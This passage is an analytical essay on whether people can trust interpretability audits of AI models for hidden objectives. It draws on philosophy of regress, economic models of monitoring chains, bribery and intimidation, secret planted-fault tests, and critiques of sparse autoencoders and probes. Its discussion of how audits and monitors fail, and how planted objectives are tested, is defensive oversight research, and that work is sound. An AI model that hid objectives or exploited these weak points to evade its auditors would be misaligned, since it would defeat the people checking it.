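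This is a good description of how most people rely on aircraft, and it helps the citizen at the end of the verification chain. She can stop trying to compare Alder with Birch and ask whether an authority would catch and punish a bad auditor. It helps the official less, because she is part of that authority, and somebody has to know whether it works. In aviation, a failure of oversight eventually produces a crash that anyone can see, but a mistaken report of "no sign" can go unnoticed, and so unpunished, for years. Verma and colleagues add that AI auditing lacks the standard tools, metrics and procedures that financial and healthcare auditors have, so it is often unclear what a regulator would be enforcing.

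Public calm doesn't prove that an authority works, either. O'Neill distinguishes between what people tell pollsters and where they place their trust. Someone who says she distrusts the water company but drinks tap water when she could buy bottled water probably trusts the company more than she admits. But when people can't opt out, their behavior is poor evidence of either trust or distrust. A citizen who applies for a benefit through a government AI system may have no other way to apply, so using it doesn't show that she trusts the people who approved it.

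Premise 3 is therefore wrong about citizens, who can reasonably rely on a working authority, but someone inside the authority still has to judge the auditors.

### Guardians who need guarding

Premise 4 extends the doubt about the auditor to everyone who vouches for her. Shapiro gives the fullest defence of it, though her subject is money and professional services. She studies what she calls impersonal trust, where people hand over property or rely on information without knowing the person they depend on or being able to supervise him. They can do without the service, spread their risk, deal only with people they know or write a detailed contract, but each option has limits. For example, a car owner can't write a useful contract with a mechanic if she doesn't know which parts should be working.

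Societies therefore appoint what Shapiro calls guardians of trust: licensing boards, inspectors, auditors, credit-rating firms, and insurers. She argues that these guardians are themselves trustees. They usually know more than the people they protect, so those people can't easily assess their competence. They work out of sight, and they need discretion to do their jobs, which they can use for their own benefit. These features made the original agents risky, so people appoint a third set of trustees to supervise the second, and the same problem recurs. "So who guards the guardians? Trust does," she writes. She compares this process to throwing good money after bad.

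Adding a guardian can even help dishonest people. She reports that some swindlers seek inspection or certification in the hope of getting an incompetent or corrupt inspector, because a pass will attract customers. Others win over cautious investors by promising that an insurance company guarantees their money, when the insurer is an empty shell run by the swindlers. Similarly, an AI developer with something to hide would have a reason to look for a weak auditor, and an auditor with weak methods would have a reason to look for an undemanding accreditation body.

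Shapiro's evidence is less bleak than her thesis. Several guardians often watch the same activity from different positions. In the American stock market of the 1980s, they included company boards, the exchanges, private auditors, state and federal regulators, lawyers looking for cases to bring, and an insurance fund. She says that when one guardian fails, the others sometimes make up for it and sometimes fail as a result. She also thinks that most guardians resist the temptation to abuse their position, and lists why abuse is so rare as an open question. She admits in her conclusion that she has generalized very broadly.

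Premise 4 is true if it means only that we can ask whether anyone who vouches for another person is reliable, but false if it means that the doubt is always as large as before. Checking whether Alder examined the right version of the model takes less skill than examining the model, so the official may have good reason to be more confident in the person who checks Alder than she was in Alder. The regress argument leaves out such differences in confidence because it classes each specialist only as vouched for or not.

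### Three ways a chain can end

Suppose you believe there is a poisonous snake under your bed because a neighbour told you that one has escaped. You ask how he knows, and he shows you a text message from the police. The head of police heard it from the director of the zoo, who heard it from the curator of the reptile house. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017), in *The Regress Problem*, use this example to introduce Agrippa's trilemma. If you keep asking for reasons, you either reach a reason and stop, come back to a reason already given, or go on for ever.

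Agrippa's fellow sceptics thought that none of the three could justify a belief. Stopping at a particular belief is arbitrary unless you have a reason for stopping there, and giving that reason continues the series. A circular argument assumes what it is supposed to establish. An endless series never reaches a source of justification. The sceptics recommended suspending judgement about what is true and following ordinary custom in practice, so a sceptic could still act on his neighbour's word about the snake. An official could likewise act on audit letters as her department always has, but she wouldn't know whether the custom was a good one.

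Aristotle ended the regress by holding that some starting points need no proof, and that people who demand a reason for everything are looking for a reason where none can be given. Philosophers call this position foundationalism. For the official, the best stopping points are things she can observe, such as the date an auditor received the model. A law that makes one regulator's decision final also ends the chain, but only administratively, because the regulator may still be wrong.

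O'Neill also accepts that chains of assurance stop. We use auditors, examiners and police officers to check up on people, and she asks whether each of these is trustworthy in turn. No such measure gives a complete guarantee, so even the most elaborate safeguards depend on trust, and "at some point we just have to trust". If we had guarantees or proofs, she says, we wouldn't need trust at all. We can still place trust well, rather than blindly, by tracing particular claims to particular sources and running some checks on them, which takes more than reading extra copies of the same newspaper.

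O'Neill's advice is harder to follow when the claim is about activations. She wants institutions to give an account of themselves to people with the time and experience to assess the evidence and report on it. For an interpretability audit, those people would be interpretability specialists. O'Neill explains why the official must stop checking at some point, but not how to tell whether she has checked enough.

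In a circle of two auditors, where Alder reviews Birch's methods and Birch reviews Alder's, each can approve the other even if both are incompetent. Philosophers known as coherentists defend a more sophisticated structure. According to Atkinson and Peijnenburg, they hold that we first justify a whole system of beliefs, and that a single belief gains support from its place in the system. For example, the official might find that an auditor's report fits the developer's records, the model's behaviour in use and a former employee's account. These sources could all be mistaken, but their mistakes would have to match by coincidence. Their agreement supports the report only if they didn't get their information from one another.

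Some philosophers, called infinitists, accept that reasons never end. In *Epistemic infinitism*, Aikin (2018) explains that they require an infinitely long chain of reasons that don't repeat. He says they must answer two questions: whether their view is just scepticism in another form, and whether it is a complete theory of justification. Even if there are infinitely many reasons, the number of interpretability specialists is finite, so this option has little practical use in auditing. It does raise the question of what is wrong with a regress.

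An endless series isn't always a fault in a theory. Every natural number has a successor, for example, and this isn't a problem for arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* illustrates a vicious regress with a bag of sugar. Anne has no sugar, so she borrows a bag from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig, who borrowed it from Devi, and so on. If the chain stops, Anne's sugar came from the last person, who is now a bag short. But if the chain never stops, Anne has a bag that nobody has lost, and we can't explain where it came from.

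The philosopher Ricki Bliss, whom the encyclopedia discusses, replies that whether a regress is vicious depends on what we wanted to explain. On her view, the sugar regress is harmless if we were asking only where each person got the sugar, since we can answer that it came from the next person along. But it is vicious if we were asking why there is any sugar in the chain at all, which we can't answer that way.

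The official is asking the second kind of question, whether anyone in the chain has good evidence about the auditor. If a professor recommends the marker on the word of a colleague, who heard it from someone else, they are all repeating another person's judgment, and a longer chain gives her no more reason to trust the marker. If the professor has watched the marker work, he gives her new evidence, even though she could still ask who vouches for him.

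In *Fading Foundations* (2017), which opens with their chapter on the trilemma, Atkinson and Peijnenburg base a solution on the idea that good reasons are typically probabilistic, making a belief more likely without making it certain. The official can then ask how likely the model is to have a fault, and how much another reviewer would change that probability, instead of whether she has a complete justification for relying on the auditor.

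### Moving trust and reducing it

Adding a specialist to the chain may make the official less likely to be wrong, or it may only change whom she relies on. A simple calculation can distinguish these cases.

Suppose that 20 per cent of models have a fault. A competent auditor misses 30 per cent of faults and raises a false alarm on 10 per cent of sound models. An incompetent auditor always reports "clean". Out of 1,000 models, 200 have a fault and 800 are sound. A competent auditor would report "clean" on 60 of the faulty models and 720 of the sound ones, so 60 of the 780 clean reports would be wrong. If the official is sure that the auditor is competent, a clean report should therefore lower her estimate of the chance of a fault from 20 per cent to 7.7 per cent.

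Now suppose she thinks there is only a 60 per cent chance that the auditor is competent. Of the 200 faulty models, 120 go to competent auditors, who miss 36, and 80 go to incompetent ones, who miss them all. That makes 116 wrong clean reports. The sound models produce 752 correct ones. The chance of a fault after a clean report is 116 out of 868, or 13.4 per cent. If *c* is the probability that the auditor is competent, the general formula is

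chance of a fault after a clean report = (0.2 − 0.14*c*) / (1 − 0.22*c*)

Next, a reviewer examines the auditor and approves her. If he approves every auditor he meets, his approval carries no information, so *c* stays at 0.6 and the risk stays at 13.4 per cent. The official now relies on the reviewer as well as the auditor, but she has only relocated her trust. Suppose instead that he approves 90 per cent of competent auditors and only 15 per cent of incompetent ones. The official still relies on another specialist, as the regress argument predicts, but his approval raises *c* from 0.6 to 0.9 and lowers the risk of her being wrong to 9.2 per cent.

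Each additional reviewer removes less doubt about the auditor's competence than the one before. The table is based on the assumption that each reviewer examines the auditor from scratch, makes mistakes independently of the others, and cuts the remaining doubt to a quarter of its previous level.

| Reviewers who approve the auditor | Chance that she is competent | Chance of a fault after a clean report |
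|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 13.4% |
| One | 90% | 9.2% |
| Two | 97.5% | 8.1% |
| Three | 99.4% | 7.8% |
| Competence certain | 100% | 7.7% |

The first reviewer lowers the risk by about 4 percentage points and the third by about 0.3. No number of reviewers can bring it below 7.7 per cent, because even a perfectly vetted auditor misses 30 per cent of faults.

These reviewers lower the risk more than the specialists in the regress argument, each of whom vouches only for the one before. Suppose the official gives the first reviewer the same 60 per cent chance of being competent as the auditor, and assumes that an incompetent reviewer approves everyone. The first reviewer's approval then raises *c* only to 0.74, and the risk falls to 11.5 per cent. If a second reviewer vouches for the first and raises confidence in him to 90 per cent, the risk falls to 9.9 per cent. A third could vouch for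 the second, and so on, but the risk would never drop below 9.2 per cent, its level if the first reviewer were certain to be competent. Each additional reviewer is further removed from the model and changes the estimate less.

Whether a finite chain is enough depends on how much risk the official can accept. If she may approve a model when the chance of a fault is below 10 per cent, one good reviewer is enough, and the conclusion of the regress argument is false in her case. If the limit is 5 per cent, no number of reviewers is enough, and she should spend the money on a better method of examining the model. If the method missed only 10 per cent of faults and the auditor had a 90 per cent chance of being competent, the risk after a clean report would be just under 5 per cent.

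Doubts about an auditor's competence don't affect every report equally. In this example, an incompetent auditor never reports a fault, so any auditor who reports one must be competent, and the chance that the fault is real is 64 per cent whatever the official thought of the auditor beforehand. Real auditors can also be incompetent in the opposite way, by reporting hidden objectives that don't exist. But if they usually fail by missing faults, the regress is a much bigger problem for reassurances than for warnings.

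Adding a reviewer can also make other people less careful. Shapiro notes that insurance may make people careless, and that clients rely on the guardians they appoint to be suspicious for them. Suppose the auditor works less thoroughly because she expects the reviewer to catch her mistakes, and her miss rate rises from 30 to 45 per cent. The risk after a clean report would then be 12.2 per cent instead of 9.2, which would remove most of the benefit of hiring the reviewer.

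The miss rate matters most of all these numbers because it sets the limit reviewers can't get past, yet the auditor's letter leaves it out. If competent auditors actually miss 60 per cent of faults, the limit is 14.3 per cent. A reviewer who confirms that the auditor applied the standard method correctly will not discover this, because the weakness is in the method.

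## Giving a monitor reason to monitor

Even a competent auditor may take less care when a reviewer will check her work, because extra care takes time and brings her no benefit. Economists treat this as an incentive problem, and it can arise at every link of a verification chain. If the official hires a reviewer to keep the auditor careful, the official also needs to know what will motivate the reviewer.

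The Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards whom husbands hired to watch their wives. In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) notes that each guard seems to need another guard, and that "an infinity of guardians is not usually available". He thinks Juvenal was too pessimistic. Some rules need no guard, as when spikes slash the tyres of anyone who leaves a car park by the wrong exit. Some guards are honest by conviction; Hurwicz calls them intervenors and believes they exist but are rare. Voters can also dismiss an elected supervisor who tolerates corrupt inspectors, so even a selfish supervisor has a reason to stop the corruption.

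Hurwicz also imagines a circle in which guard 1 watches a treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3. Guard 1 is then indirectly checking the checks on himself. The circle replaces an infinite series of guards with three, but Hurwicz says it works only if watching people makes them truthful, which is the thing in doubt. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, adds that the guards could easily collude, because each has some indirect control over his own guard. If Alder reviewed the firm that reviewed Alder's reviewer, all three would have a reason to be lenient.

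### Trick questions

Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, designed a contract that gives a monitor a selfish reason to do the work and report the result. He explains it in a 2010 working paper of the same name with the example of Ann, who owns a restaurant and hires Bob to count the till every night and report whether the money matches the bills. Ann is too busy to check. If she pays Bob the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie but no reason to count either. If she pays a bonus for finding a mismatch, he will report one every night without counting. If she pays a bonus for finding no mismatch, he will report every night that the money matches, again without counting.

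In Rahman's solution, Ann takes money from the till on some nights without telling Bob. On those nights she pays him only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't. Bob has to count the money to find out which answer will earn his wage.

The general version has an owner, a worker called Friday, and a monitor called Robinson. Only Robinson can see whether Friday works. Each morning, the owner secretly tells Friday either to work or to idle. Robinson watches Friday and reports, and the owner pays Robinson only if the report matches the instruction. Friday earns his wage when the owner told him to work and Robinson reports that he did.

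Suppose watching takes Robinson $10 worth of effort a day, and the owner tells Friday to idle on one day in ten, chosen at random. Robinson earns $20 for correctly reporting work and $180 for correctly reporting idleness.

| What Robinson does | Average pay per day | Cost of effort | Average gain per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watches and reports what he sees | $36 | $10 | $26 |
| Doesn't watch and always reports work | $18 | $0 | $18 |
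| Doesn't watch and always reports idleness | $18 | $0 | $18 |

Robinson does best by watching. The owner has to pay more for the rarer answer, because otherwise Robinson could give the common one every day without watching. If the owner paid the same amount for every correct report, that amount would have to be at least $100 to make watching worthwhile.

Idle days are wasteful, so the owner wants as few as possible. But if Friday idled on only one day in a hundred, Robinson would need at least $1,000 for each idle day he spotted. Rahman acknowledges that payments can't grow without limit in practice. An owner with a limited budget therefore has to accept more idle days.

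Rahman argues that the contract also ends the regress. Robinson might replace careful watching with a shortcut. If the shortcut changes his reports, he will sometimes get the trick questions wrong and lose money. If it never changes them, whatever Friday does, it is as good as watching and nobody needs to prevent it. He might then find a shortcut for the shortcut, but he has only a finite number of possible actions, so the series ends with behaviour that still catches Friday and that Robinson has no reason to abandon.

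Many organisations already use something similar. Rahman cites American airport security, which superimposes images of bombs on baggage screeners' monitors, and police departments that dropped wallets of marked money near patrol officers to see whether the officers would hand them in. An official could plant hidden objectives in some of the models she sends to Alder and pay the firm based on whether it finds them.

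### What the contract requires

Robinson must not be able to tell a trick question from a real one. This is easy to arrange with Friday, who looks the same whether he idles on instruction or from laziness. It is much harder to make a planted objective look like a natural one, and trials of interpretability auditors depend heavily on that resemblance. Alder could earn full pay with a shortcut that finds planted objectives but misses natural ones, and that shortcut would be useless to the official.

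Real faults would create a further difficulty. In Rahman's model, Friday obeys his instructions because his pay makes it worthwhile. Suppose instead that he idles on 2 per cent of the days when he is told to work. Over 1,000 days, Robinson sees 100 days of planted idleness and 18 of real idleness. He earns $180 for reporting each planted day but loses $20 for reporting each real one, because his report doesn't match the instruction. If he can't tell them apart, he will still report them all, but if he can, he will do better by keeping quiet about the real ones. The official would therefore need a specialist to investigate any unplanned fault that Alder reported before refusing to pay for it.

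The contract also depends on Friday and Robinson not colluding. If Friday reveals his instruction, Robinson can collect his pay without watching. Rahman replies that the two could just as well ignore each other's messages, and he describes a payment scheme that gives Friday no reason to pass on his instruction truthfully. But he concedes that the scheme cannot stop Robinson from buying the information. Strulovici (2020) adds in *Can Society Function Without Ethical Agents?* that the contract suits repeated tasks in which someone can fake a violation with little harm to society. Planting an objective in an unreleased copy of a model might meet this condition, since the public never uses the copy.

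Finally, everyone has to trust the owner to keep the instructions secret, record them accurately and pay as promised. Rahman describes a version with a second worker in which the payments between Robinson and the workers add up to zero. The owner then has nothing to gain by lying about the instructions, and Rahman concludes that "nobody needs to monitor the principal". This is convincing for an owner who doesn't care what the auditor reports, but an official whose minister wants to launch the service in the spring might tip off the auditor or plant only faults that are easy to find.

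The developer would be a worse choice to set the tests. Rahman considers a case where Friday runs the scheme himself. Friday could instruct himself to idle, secretly work instead, and then refuse to pay Robinson for reporting that he worked. A developer that tested its own auditor could likewise claim to have planted a fault that was never there. The tester should therefore be someone who gains nothing from either answer. We would still have to trust the tester, but a tester who planted a fault already knows the answer and doesn't have to find it by reading activations.

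### Bribes between neighbours

If no tester knows the answer, each monitor's pay has to depend on what the next monitor reports. Strulovici's 2021 paper examines such a chain. A suspect may or may not commit a crime. The first monitor can investigate at some cost or do nothing. Either way, she then accuses the suspect or reports finding nothing. If she accuses him, a second monitor can investigate whether she had any evidence. If the second accuses the first of inventing the charge, a third can investigate the second, and so on until someone reports finding nothing. Each accuser receives a reward, and each accused person pays a fine. A monitor who discovers wrongdoing can also take a bribe from the person she investigated to hide it.

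To prevent bribery, the reward for exposing someone has to be at least as large as that person's fine. If the reward is $60 and the fine is $100, a bribe of $80 leaves both the monitor and the person being monitored better off. But the fine for a false accusation has to exceed the reward by some margin, because false accusers don't always get caught. Otherwise, monitors will accuse people without investigating.

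These requirements raise the payments at every link. Suppose a false accuser has an 80 per cent chance of paying the fine. A reward of $100 then requires a fine of $125. The next monitor needs a reward of at least $125 to turn down a bribe, which requires a fine of about $156. Ten links after the first monitor, the reward is $931, and after twenty it is nearly $8,700.

Strulovici proves that if investigations sometimes fail and rewards have any upper limit, no monitor in a chain without bribery will investigate and report truthfully. Once rewards can't rise any further, some monitor has no reason to be honest. The monitor before her knows that no one will honestly check her own report, so she has no reason to be honest either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier monitor.

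In this basic model, a report of finding nothing ends the investigation, but that is the kind of report the official worries about. Strulovici therefore sketches an extension in which monitors who accuse nobody can also be investigated. The fines still grow without limit if an investigator's chance of catching a false accuser, plus her chance of catching someone who did no work or hid evidence, is less than 100 per cent. In interpretability, the latter chance is probably small, because an analyst who never looked at a layer may hand in the same result as one who looked and found nothing.

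The theorem assumes that monitors have no ethical motives and that neighbours in the chain can pay each other secretly. Real auditors often have scruples, but they could also be bribed without money, for example with the promise of a favourable review next year. Strulovici suggests that having several monitors at each level might make collusion harder, since they would all have to agree to hide a finding.

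### Evidence that runs out

Strulovici's 2020 paper leaves out bribery and finds a different way for a chain of monitors to fail. Sports authorities often divide an athlete's blood into two samples. One laboratory tests the first, and if the result suggests doping, another tests the second. That test uses up the remaining blood, so nobody can contradict the second laboratory. If it doesn't care about the truth, it has no reason to pay for the test, and its report will be uninformative. The first laboratory then has no reason to do its own test, because whether the second agrees with it won't depend on what is in the blood.

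A larger supply of blood wouldn't help. Even with 1,000 samples, the laboratories can foresee that samples will become scarce if everyone does the work, and by backward induction the same problem arises at the first sample. But if the evidence never runs out, suitable rewards can make even selfish investigators truthful. Checking a mathematical proof doesn't use it up, so we can reward checkers whom later checkers vindicate and punish those they contradict.

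Anyone with a copy of an AI model can run the same texts through the same layers as often as they like, so the model, like a proof and unlike a blood sample, is not used up by examination. But the developer can still make access scarce by giving it to one firm for a few days and then withdrawing it. If nobody else will ever examine that version of the model, Alder is in the same position as the second laboratory. The official could improve Alder's incentives by requiring the developer to preserve the version and let another firm examine it later. This works only if the later firm's findings depend on what is in the model. Strulovici's proof assumes that the errors in each investigator's evidence are independent of the errors in the others', but firms that shared a faulty tool could confirm one another's mistakes indefinitely.

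Believing that an examiner is honest can also give others in the chain a reason to be honest. If the first laboratory expects the second to test the blood honestly, it has a reason to test honestly too. Strulovici notes that even a small chance of an honest examiner can be enough if the rewards and punishments are large. Hurwicz's intervenors could therefore influence many people who don't share their scruples, provided those people believe the intervenors exist. But an honest auditor whom everyone thinks corrupt can't discipline the others, and citizens will reasonably ignore her findings.

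### Threats and secret bonuses

A monitor may want to report a fault but fear retaliation. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) studies an authority that relies on a monitor's complaints to decide when to intervene. The person she watches can't see her message, but he can see whether the authority intervenes, and he can threaten to punish her if it does.

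The obvious policy of acting mainly on complaints makes complaints less likely. Suppose the official investigates after 80 per cent of complaints and in only 1 per cent of cases without one. A developer that sees investigators arrive can be almost certain that someone complained. It can threaten to ruin the likely source's career whenever investigators arrive. If the threat silences everyone, the developer will have to carry it out only in the 1 per cent of cases that the official investigates anyway.

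The remedy is to make interventions less revealing. If the official investigated after 40 per cent of complaints and in 10 per cent of other cases, an investigation would be only four times as likely after a complaint as without one, instead of 80 times, and the source could plausibly deny having complained. The threat would also be a greater burden on the developer, which would have to punish someone in 10 per cent of cases even if nobody complained. Chassang and Padró i Miquel advise authorities to get people to complain first, then increase enforcement while keeping this ratio constant. The official could later raise the rates to 80 and 20 per cent. The drawback is that she would investigate more developers who had done nothing wrong.

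This approach would suit an analyst at Alder or an employee of the developer better than it would suit Alder, which signs its letter and so can't deny having written it. It also shows that the official can learn little from silence, which may mean that there is nothing to report or that the threats are working. To illustrate the second possibility, Chassang and Padró i Miquel cite a study of eBay, where buyers and sellers could retaliate against bad reviews and 99.1 per cent of the feedback was positive.

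Secrecy can make bribery harder as well. *Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2017) proposes varying what monitors stand to lose by lying, and hiding the amount from the people they monitor. Suppose a factory gains $60,000 by dumping waste illegally and loses $100,000 if an inspector reports it. An inspector who hides the evidence has a 50 per cent chance of being found out and losing her bonus. If every inspector has a known bonus of $120,000, the factory must pay a $60,000 bribe to make up for the risk, which uses up its gain from dumping. A smaller bonus would leave the factory with a profit.

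Now suppose that only 60 per cent of inspectors have the $120,000 bonus, the rest have none, and the factory can't tell which is which. A bribe of $60,000 still uses up the factory's gain. A tiny bribe works on the 40 per cent with no bonus, but the others report the factory, so on average the factory gains nothing. The authority has made dumping just as unattractive at an average cost of $72,000 per inspector, 40 per cent less than if every inspector had the bonus. In a simple version of their model, Ortner and Chassang find that the best distribution of payments can save more than half the cost under plausible assumptions.

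The saving isn't guaranteed. Inspectors already differ in how reluctant they are to take bribes, and if the factory can't observe this, adding more uncertainty sometimes makes things worse. The scheme also fails if inspectors can prove to the factory how much they earn.

The assumed 50 per cent chance of detecting a lie is a bigger problem for AI auditing. Ortner and Chassang suggest that authorities can detect false reports through random rechecks, tips or delayed consequences such as visible pollution, but a suppressed finding about a model's activations might never have visible consequences. If the chance of detection were 5 per cent, the known bonus would have to be $1.2 million to deter the same bribe.

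### Reputation when few people can judge the work

Reputation might be a cheaper way than bonuses to motivate a monitor. Villagers in rural Japan once had to stop one another from taking too much from shared forests, where it was hard to see who was cutting wood. They hired detectives to patrol the forests and fine offenders. The detectives could have taken bribes or imposed unfair penalties, but there were few of them and their conduct was easier to observe than the villagers', so they had reputations to protect.

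*The social leverage effect* (Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues, 2024) turns this example into a mathematical model. People can sometimes cheat someone who trusts them, and at other times can contribute to an institution that detects and punishes cheats. Others occasionally see what they do and decide whether to trust them in future. Contributing requires a smaller sacrifice than resisting the temptation to cheat, and others are more likely to notice it. Concern for reputation can therefore be strong enough to sustain the institution even when it is too weak to prevent cheating directly. The institution then makes cheating less attractive, and no further guard is needed.

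In their numerical example, others observe contributions 75 per cent of the time but honesty or cheating only 25 per cent of the time, and people give up a third as much by contributing as by being honest. An institution that produces three units of incentive from each unit contributed could sustain cooperation where reputation alone would fail, but one that produces only a third of a unit makes little difference. People also have to be patient enough to give something up now to be trusted later. Lie-Panis and colleagues keep the model simple and leave for future work the possibility that people might exploit the institution for personal gain, as a corrupt detective would.

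*Julie Lie-Panis on Guarding the Guardians*, an essay for a general audience, extends the idea to aviation. Supervisors check mechanics, airline safety departments check the supervisors, national authorities audit the airlines, and elected officials answer for the authorities. Each successive level has fewer people to watch, and their actions are more visible.

AI auditing fits part of this picture. There are only a few audit firms, and an honest audit probably costs a firm less than delaying a model costs its developer. A firm that expects to be in business for decades also has reason to protect its name, though one that needs its next contract to survive may give that less weight. But having fewer people to watch doesn't necessarily make their work easier to judge. The official can't see whether Alder's analysts examined the latents carefully, and neither can the citizens whose good opinion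 is supposed to keep Alder honest.

The errors people notice may also push auditors in the wrong direction. A villager who pays an unfair fine knows he is innocent and will complain about the detective. A falsely accused developer will do the same, and it employs specialists who can explain the mistake in public. When an auditor misses a hidden objective, nobody may know enough to complain. An auditing firm that cared only about its reputation would then have reason to avoid false alarms, even if that meant missing real faults.

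Secret tests could correct this imbalance by making missed faults visible. If a tester deposits a sealed list of the planted faults before the audit and opens it afterwards, anyone can compare the list with Alder's report and count the faults Alder missed. The public would still have to trust that the tester chose realistic faults and didn't leak the list.

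## What interpretability auditors can be shown to find

How well Alder's analysts would do on a secret test depends partly on whether interpretability methods work, and specialists disagree about that.

### One network, many explanations

Even if Alder's explanation of how a model reaches its answers passes every test that interpretability researchers normally apply, a different explanation might pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and had learned XOR, a logical function that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1.

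A network can compute this in more than one way. It could check that at least one input is 1 and then rule out the case where both are. Or it could check for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", and output 1 if either holds. A full explanation includes the steps the network takes and the neurons that carry them out.

Researchers often begin by looking for a circuit, a part of the network that still gives the right answers when they remove everything else. In one tiny network, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly, and they could interpret each circuit as an average of about 536 different combinations of logical steps. That makes more than 45,000 explanations of the same network, most of them incompatible with one another. The team also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two ways of computing XOR and looking for neurons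 that matched the steps. They counted a match as perfect if changing the neurons always had the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding step. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each method.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the networks' hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, probably because it left fewer neurons for each function.

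The usual reply is that an explanation can be useful without being unique. Physicists, for example, have two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world in different terms and predict the same motions. Méloux and colleagues discuss this reply and accept that their networks differ drastically from large language models. But they think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should show why. They still found 3,209 circuits in the last few layers of a somewhat larger network that told handwritten 0s from 1s.

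The reply works for some of the claims an official might receive. If Alder predicts that switching off a component will stop the model from refusing requests, and it does, it doesn't matter that another explanation makes the same prediction. But the claim that a model has no hidden objective is partly about untested situations. Two explanations can fit every tested input and still differ in what they predict for those situations, so finding a harmless explanation doesn't rule out a harmful one that fits the evidence equally well.

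### Patterns in networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested many places without correcting for chance. If you test 1,000 places and accept any result that has a 5 per cent chance of occurring by accident, about 50 will pass even when there is nothing to find.

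*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results about neural networks. Researchers have applied probes, sparse autoencoders and several other methods to untrained networks with random parameters and obtained plausible explanations. In the paper's own demonstration, a probe on a random network distinguished positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance. A random network's activations still contain some information about the words in its input, so a probe can detect that information whether or not the network uses it.

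Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a larger test on Pythia, a family of open language models with between 70 million and about 7 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on the trained models and on copies with random parameters. Another AI model then described what each sampled latent responded to and used the description to predict where the latent would activate. Researchers often treat accurate predictions as a sign that an autoencoder has found real concepts. In many settings, the random copies scored about as well as the trained models. Scores fell to about chance only in a control that gave every appearance of a word a new random code, which destroyed the patterns in the text.

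So the score seems to reflect patterns in language as well as anything the model has learned. But Heap and colleagues found that latents from trained models responded to a wider range of words in later layers, which suggests more abstract concepts, while those from random models mostly responded to one or a few words. The scores also separated trained from random models better when the models were small. The autoencoders may therefore be finding something real that the usual score doesn't measure. An official should still give no weight to a high average score in Alder's report.

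*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running every analysis on randomised versions of the model too. If the real model gives a stronger result than all 20 random versions, chance alone would produce this at most 1 time in 21, which meets the usual 5 per cent standard. Some of these comparisons require very little computation. The paper answers the objection that researchers should simply invent better methods by pointing out that many of the improvements so far have been statistical checks of this kind, which researchers introduced one method at a time. The official does not need to understand the analysis to ask whether Alder ran such a comparison.

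### Comparison with simpler methods

A tool can find something real and still perform worse than a simpler one. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods at detecting whether a text expressed a given concept and at steering, which means making a model bring the concept into its answers while still answering fluently and to the point. The comparison used 500 concepts for each of four layers, two layers in each of two open models from Google.

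The detection score in the table is the probability that a text with the concept gets a higher rating than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Steering scores run from 0 to 2. "Difference in means" subtracts the average activations for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it.

| Method | Detecting a concept | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
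| Asking a model in plain words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | not applicable |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The autoencoders did much worse than a program that only counts words, which is evidence against them. But the best detector also reads activations, so these results don't count against looking inside models in general.

Wu and colleagues suspected that poor labels were partly responsible, since an AI model had guessed what each latent stood for. When they used labelled examples to choose the best latent for each concept, the detection score rose to 0.917. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) pursued this idea in *Steering LLMs?* by matching latents with the tags users attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and keeping the 50 best matches. With these labels, steering on several sites worked about as well as a standard method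 of retraining the model, though not as well as asking the model in plain words.

Bad labels therefore explain much of the poor result. But Jørgensen and Hansen could choose the topics that their autoencoders represented best, which an auditor looking for a hidden objective can't do.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) raises a more basic doubt by showing that an autoencoder can score about as well as an ordinary one without learning most of what it is supposed to learn. The researchers trained autoencoders while holding some of the parameters at or near random values, which limited how much they could learn. These partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders, and 0.73, compared with 0.72, on a test of making precise changes to a model.

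In another experiment, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Three of the four types of autoencoder recovered between 7 and 9 per cent of the features, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. All four found mainly the most common features. Real activations may be different, but the result is worrying for auditors because a hidden objective that affects only a few conversations would probably be a rare feature.

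Defenders of sparse autoencoders answer that critics have tested the method on the wrong task. *Position* (2025), which argues for using autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, points out that the negative studies tested for concepts someone had specified beforehand. Methods that learn from labelled examples have an advantage on such tests. Autoencoders need no labels, so they might find a concept that nobody thought to look for. This defence is relevant because an official who fears a hidden objective usually can't tell the auditor what it is.

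The people who use the tools can make mistakes too. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur et al., 2020) reported that data scientists often put too much trust in the displays of earlier interpretability tools. The best way to allow for both kinds of error is to test the auditor and the tools together.

### Trials with a known answer

In a known-answer test, a tester plants a fault in a model, gives the model to an auditor who doesn't know what the fault is, and compares the auditor's report with the planted fault. Rahman's contract uses trick questions of this kind to keep a monitor working, but they can also measure how good the monitor is.

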